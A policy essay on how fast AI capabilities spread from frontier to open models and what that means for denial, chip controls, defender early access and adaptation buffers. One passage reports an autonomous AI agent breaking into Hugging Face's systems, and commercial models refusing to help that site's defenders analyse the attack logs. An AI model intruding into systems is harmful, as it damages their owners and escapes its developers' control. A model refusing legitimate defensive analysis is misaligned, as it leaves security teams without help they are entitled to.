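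A fair test would time the spread of many capabilities of the same kind in the same way. Mandiant's time to exploit comes fairly close, but it measures only how soon attackers first exploit a flaw. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that the average fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. According to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*, zero-days made up 70% of the exploited flaws in 2023, up from about 60% in earlier years.

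The larger share of zero-days lowers the average by itself. If, for illustration, attackers always exploited zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 110 days after it, the average would fall from 32 days to 19 as the share of zero-days rose from 60% to 70%. But Mandiant also found that attackers were exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure, so some of the acceleration is probably real. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* adds that the dates of first exploitation are often unpublished or known only to the month or quarter.

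Researchers have also repeatedly measured the gap between open-weight and closed AI models. It has not clearly shortened since 2023, according to Epoch AI's average.

### Expert rivals and everyone else

Two patterns hold even though the spread was timed differently across cases. Tools that work on almost any target spread faster than tools that require knowledge of a particular one. Expert rivals usually catch up long before ordinary people can use a capability.

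Mass use came later than replication in all seven rows of the table that have figures for both. It took about 1.2 times as long as replication for altered faces, 4 times as long for GPT-3 and 15 times as long for cloned voices, so a short replication lag is a poor guide to when mass use will begin. Mass use could still come first if a developer gives the public a capability before any rival has matched it, as NVIDIA may have done with StyleGAN.

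Mass use usually began when someone made the capability easy to use. Netscape put encryption into its browser, ransomware developers rented out their programs, forum members wrote FakeApp, and ElevenLabs opened a website. These steps mostly required product design and a reason to attract users, so their timing is harder to predict than a fall in computing costs.

Criminals can also buy the other things they need to use a capability. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks and pass their access to ransomware gangs, which therefore do not need to be good at breaking in themselves. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware in advance.

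AI models that can hack could narrow the gap between experts and everyone else by doing some of the expert's work. So far, users need some expertise themselves, since GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits depended on expensive preparation by Ament and colleagues. Users would need less if somebody packaged such a setup and sold it, as ransomware developers did with their tools.

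## What the lags imply for nonproliferation

Someone will probably eventually sell an AI hacking tool that requires no expertise. Governments and AI companies can try to delay this, prepare for it, or do both.

### The case for denial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes one of the most detailed cases for keeping dangerous AI capabilities in a few hands. It proposes that governments treat the most dangerous AI models like the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and deny them to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

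One proposal would let anyone have a technology that mainly helps defenders, but would restrict one that mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. It would restrict AI models that can engineer viruses or attack power grids. A new virus can spread before anyone develops a treatment. Operators of critical infrastructure often leave software flaws unfixed for years, because their systems have to run without interruption or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs to find only one.

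They propose three kinds of control:

- Chip security means knowing where every advanced AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence for each sale, inspectors would check that chips were where their owners said, and a chip could shut itself down after crossing a border without permission.
- Information security means protecting model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. Governments would also agree to ban the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.
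- AI security means building models that refuse dangerous requests, and checking customers' identities before lifting restrictions for those with a legitimate need, such as virologists.

Chips are central to the plan because they are physical goods that inspectors can count. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. They expect each layer of control to fail sometimes and rely on the others to compensate. They write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" but would give governments time to prepare.

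Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, consider more generally when such restrictions are worth their cost. They divide misuse into three stages: someone obtains a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces the consequences. Restrictions on the capability itself tend to block the most legitimate use. For example, a model that refuses to write about violence cannot help someone analyse a war novel. They therefore prefer later measures where these work, such as removing deepfakes from social media or prosecuting the people who make them. They think restrictions on capabilities are most justified under some or all of these conditions:

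- The potential harm is especially severe.
- Later measures would not work well enough alone.
- Developers can restrict misuse without getting in the way of most legitimate users.

None of these conditions covers how long a restriction will last. OpenAI's limits on DALL-E 2 were fairly well targeted, but within four and a half months anyone could download Stable Diffusion instead.

### A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper

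Toner agrees with proponents of denial that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that somebody would attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she objects that a policy of denial must target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, and the cost of reaching any fixed capability keeps falling. The frontier is easier to control because only a few companies can afford the enormous computing clusters it requires.

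The number of developers a government has to watch can therefore grow quickly. A rule covering every model trained with more computing power than GPT-3 would have affected very few developers in 2020. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that by 2024 it would have covered 56 models from 29 organisations.

Even a rule like that would miss a growing number of dangerous models unless the government kept tightening it. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and the number needed falls by three-quarters each year. After three years, 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations are enough. To keep covering the ability, the government would have to lower its threshold 64-fold, which would bring in many developers with no interest in dangerous abilities. The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite does not prevent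 this, because more computing power can improve performance even while the amount needed for a given level of performance falls.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two other ways a model can stay below a threshold based on training computation. Its developer can distil it from a stronger model. Users can also get more out of the finished model by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best, and the threshold does not count this extra computation.

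Toner concludes that a serious attempt at lasting denial would become more invasive and less effective every year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of denial to say how far governments should go, and whether they should ban open-weight models, require approval for every new model, or restrict where AI researchers can travel.

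When Toner presses supporters of denial, she finds that they often want only to delay open releases by a year or two, protect models better against theft, and give defenders time to prepare. She does not object to these goals. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading, but they describe nonproliferation as temporary, which suggests that the two sides are closer than the debate implies. They still disagree about how much intrusion a few extra months of delay would justify.

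### Using the delay to adapt

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available. In that time, defenders could warn power grid operators, build the newest models' abilities into security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. For biological threats, she suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and faster vaccine production. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

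The buffer can begin before anyone demonstrates a capability. If testers see it coming six months before a frontier model has it, and an open-weight model follows five months later, defenders have eleven months to prepare instead of five. Toner thinks this early warning has already come for models that can help novices make known pathogens. She also supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer by slowing the spread of capabilities, including keeping frontier models private for a time.

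Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations for an attack by when they act. For critical infrastructure, avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through international agreements to prosecute hackers. Defence stops an attempt from succeeding, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, through backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Remedies are useful whatever tool the attacker used, so governments can prepare them without knowing exactly what the next model will be able to do.

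Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation weakens defences. If safety depends on a few companies guarding their models, a single leak can undo it, and people may have neglected other defences by then. A market with few models also exposes many applications to the same flaw, as the dominance of Windows in the 2000s helped worms spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to cybersecurity as an area where preparation has worked. Free programs have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders made them a standard part of their work. But they concede that in the early days of the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping websites. They also admit that preparation requires cooperation among many agencies and companies, which the US government is bad at organising. This weakens their case considerably, because a government can order a handful of AI companies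 to delay a release, but protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities takes money and often years.

### Harms that take longer than months to prepare for

A buffer of a few months is too short for some defences. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that there is still no vaccine for HIV and no adequate protection against nuclear bombs. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers became clear. Toner acknowledges that several new threats could arrive together, or that the necessary defences could be too hard to build in time. Pilz and colleagues warn that oversight of computing power and defensive measures may both be insufficient if AI lets individuals cause severe harm.

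For biological weapons, the best answer to this objection is to control the complements. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Hendrycks and colleagues also support such checks. Screening is still a form of denial, but it applies to a physical product that nobody can copy like a file. The history of Stuxnet suggests that a missing complement can hold attackers back for years after they have the code, as long as the complement stays hard to get.

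This answer works less well for hacking, since an attacker may need little beyond a computer and an internet connection. Infrastructure companies still have some quick options when they can't update their software. For example, Iran-linked hackers attacked American water utilities through controllers that were reachable from the internet, and a utility can disconnect a controller much faster than it can replace one.

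People disagree about whether AI favours attackers partly because they have different systems in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor think that automated tools for finding flaws tend to help defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI favours attackers of critical infrastructure, though they accept that frequently updated software such as Chrome can be more resilient. Both views could be right, in which case releasing an AI tool that makes browsers safer could also put power grids at greater risk.

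### Criminals and rival states

For keeping a capability from criminals, the relevant lag is the time until they can first get an adequate model, while a state trying to keep its lead over a rival state needs to know how long the rival would take to overtake it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation only for the first goal. They consider it implausible for companies to protect their weights from a superpower's spies. Doing so could take years and would drive away many of the Chinese researchers American companies depend on. They rely instead on deterrence to restrain rival states, with each state threatening to sabotage any AI project it considers too dangerous.

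*Agreements Have a Clock* shows why calendar lag and catch-up time can differ. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and it copies faster when there is more to copy. Suppose the follower is 60 points behind on some test and both sides gain 10 points a month, which makes the calendar lag six months. Of the follower's 10 points a month, 2 come from its own research and 8 from copying.

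If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it is still about 19 points behind after six months. The paper gives the catch-up time as (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a), where G is the starting gap, a is the monthly gain from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Here δ is 8/60, so the catch-up time is 7.5 × ln 5, or about twelve months.

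The follower reaches today's frontier in six months if the leader keeps advancing, but in twelve if the leader stops. This difference also affects criminals who depend on the follower's open-weight models. If most of the copying is distillation, a company might gain part of the extra six months by keeping its newest models private while continuing its research.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and should not be used as a forecast. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. The paper calculates a share of 81% by assuming a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time.

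The catch-up time also shrinks during an agreed pause, because both countries keep acquiring chips. In the paper's example, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. That would fall to 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

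### What chip controls can delay

Chip controls are better for keeping a lead over a rival than for keeping a capability from criminals. Toner writes that they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She similarly thinks chips that report their location would do little against terrorists but might help the United States and China verify an agreement.

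*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. This result also depends on the paper's assumptions, including how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research.

The record since the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 is less encouraging. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score within six months, with perhaps an eleventh of the training computation, so a large shortage of computing power need not produce a long lag. The controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese models might have come even closer without them.

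*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that chip restrictions would also fail to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods unless they capped computing power very tightly. Caps that tight would slow useful research too.

Chip controls affect criminals mostly indirectly, by slowing the companies whose open-weight models criminals might use. Commey points out that once a Chinese company has trained a model, American chip controls cannot stop it from publishing the weights. The largest models still need many chips to run, but criminals can rent chips unless cloud companies check their customers. Models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card also tend to catch up after about a year. Restrictions on running a model may therefore last somewhat longer than restrictions on obtaining it, but not indefinitely.

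The controls can also change. In January 2026 the US government relaxed its rules for chips up to the class of NVIDIA's H200. Commey reports that it previously refused by default to let eligible Chinese customers have these chips, and now decides case by case. A strategy that needs ten years of scarcity depends on several governments keeping the same policy for that long.

### When restriction delays the defenders

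Commey's model shows how restriction can delay defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to hold back. In its baseline, sophisticated adversaries who cannot use a restricted model take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, while defenders take 1.43 years. These values are illustrative and assume that attackers are willing to steal a model or use false accounts and that defenders are not.

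If success rates were constant, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year. Releasing the model at the start would have given it to everyone, so the release would have made a difference to the 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders who would still have lacked a substitute. If the model were equally useful to both groups, the release would have helped defenders more.

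The fact that some attackers could get a comparable model elsewhere is not enough to justify a release. Many low-skilled attackers have no other way to get one, so a release gives them the full capability. A model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence, and nobody can recall it if the decision turns out to be wrong. Commey therefore keeps separate counts of the attackers a release would newly enable and those who could have found a substitute.

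Restrictions can hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its security team asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, examining more than 17,000 recorded actions. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Commey cautions that one incident does not show how often safeguards obstruct defenders or how much an open-weight model helps them.

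Commey also compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy came out best.

| Policy | Main set of assumptions | Wider range of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep the model under the developer's control | 18.3% | 32.3% |
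| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Widening the range alone made permanent control almost as successful as immediate release with safeguards. The model is more useful for showing what a decision depends on, especially how many low-skilled attackers a release would enable and how much defenders would do with wider access.

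### The chance that defenders deploy first

Early access helps defenders only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was an attempt to give them that chance. Commey derives the probability of success from the rate at which defenders deploy protection (m per year), the rate at which adversaries acquire a comparable model (s per year), and the length of the window before public release (T years). Defenders therefore take 1/m years on average, and adversaries take 1/s years.

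1. The chance that a defender deploys protection in a very short interval dt at time t is m × e^(−mt) × dt.
2. The chance that the adversary still has no comparable model at that time is e^(−st).
3. Multiplying these gives the chance that the defender deploys then and is first: m × e^(−(m+s)t) × dt.
4. Adding up this chance over every moment from 0 to T gives the formula:

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)T))

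The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side succeeds before the window closes. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defender succeeds first.

Suppose adversaries need six months on average (s = 2) and the window also lasts six months (T = 0.5). Defenders who need three months on average (m = 4) have a chance of 4/6 × (1 − e^(−3)), or about 63%. For defenders who need a year (m = 1), the chance is 1/3 × (1 − e^(−1.5)), or about 26%. The table adds longer windows and defenders of intermediate speed.

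| Average time defenders need | Six-month window | One-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 months | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 12 months | 26% | 32% | 33% |

Doubling the secrecy window raises the chance of success by no more than six percentage points, because adversaries may get a comparable model whether or not the developer publishes its own. Cutting defenders' deployment time from a year to six months raises it by 17 points. In these examples, money spent on installing fixes faster would help more than a longer window. In a more extreme case from Commey, where adversaries need three months and defenders need two years, even a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time.

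The formula assumes that each side's rate of success stays constant, so an adversary that has not yet acquired the model is as likely to do so in one week as in any other. This assumption is reasonable for theft but poor for a competitor that has to train a model. If adversaries always needed exactly six months, the chance for the fastest defenders in the table would rise from 63% to 86%, and for the slowest from 26% to 39%. The measured lags in hacking ability are four to seven months, but they measure how long open-weight models take to catch up, not how long a particular attacker takes to get a comparable model by any route.

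The formula also assumes that the two sides' successes are independent, that a substitute is either adequate or not, and that the protection works, meaning that none of the selected defenders leaks the model. Giving more defenders a copy protects more systems but makes a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA more likely. Giving them hosted access instead of copies reduces this risk.

The result applies to a single typical deployment. If 1,000 hospitals each had a 63% chance of being protected in time, about 370 would still be exposed on average, and an attacker who wants a ransom needs to breach only one of them.

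### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

The idea of a head start for defenders comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the software's maker before publishing the details. Arora, Telang and Xu, whose work Commey summarises, calculated what delay before publication would benefit society most. A delay gives the maker time to write a fix, but someone else may discover the flaw in the meantime.

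In 2019 both sides of the argument about GPT-2 cited the way security researchers disclose software flaws. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, who helped build a free copy of the model, objected that researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, and that OpenAI was waiting much longer.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that comparing AI research with software vulnerabilities can mislead. A software maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. But many misuses of AI exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. A company could stop trusting voices, but that would be costly and inconvenient. They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

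The comparison with disclosing a software flaw fits AI models that hack better than it fits cloned voices, because software makers can fix the flaws the models find. But releasing a model does more than disclose one flaw, since others can keep using the model to find new ones. Even if Glasswing's participants fixed every flaw that Mythos Preview found, they would still have to check the code they write next year. A head start therefore gives them lasting protection only if they keep using models at least as good as the attackers'.

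Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what a developer publishes. A paper describing a new idea mostly helps experts, while trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Delaying the release of an easy-to-use tool could therefore still prevent harm when the method behind it is already public.

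Commey thinks the case for withholding a model is weaker when another developer is likely to release a similar one, because adversaries could use that one instead. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set such releases aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every developer could justify publishing by pointing to the others. Their rule makes sense for developers who can coordinate, but it is less useful to an American company deciding whether to withhold a model when a Chinese competitor will publish its own regardless.

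### How long a delay each policy needs

| Policy | The delay that matters | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent denial to criminals | Time until they can get the capability by any route | Indefinitely |
| Early access for defenders | Time until adversaries have a comparable model | Longer than defenders take to install protection |
| An adaptation buffer | Time from a credible warning to wide availability | Longer than the most important defences take to build |
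| A lead over a rival state | Catch-up time | Longer than the leader needs for whatever it wants to do with the lead |
| An agreement to pause | Catch-up time, which shrinks as both sides add chips | Longer than it takes to detect cheating and restart |
| Control of a physical complement | Time until attackers can get the complement | For as long as the threat lasts |

The same lag can be long enough for one defender and far too short for another. A browser maker that ships weekly updates can release 17 to 30 in four to seven months. A power company that updates a control system once every ten years will probably not update it in that time, though it could disconnect the system from the internet, prepare backups and rehearse a restart. It would need a lag about twenty times as long to fit in the update.
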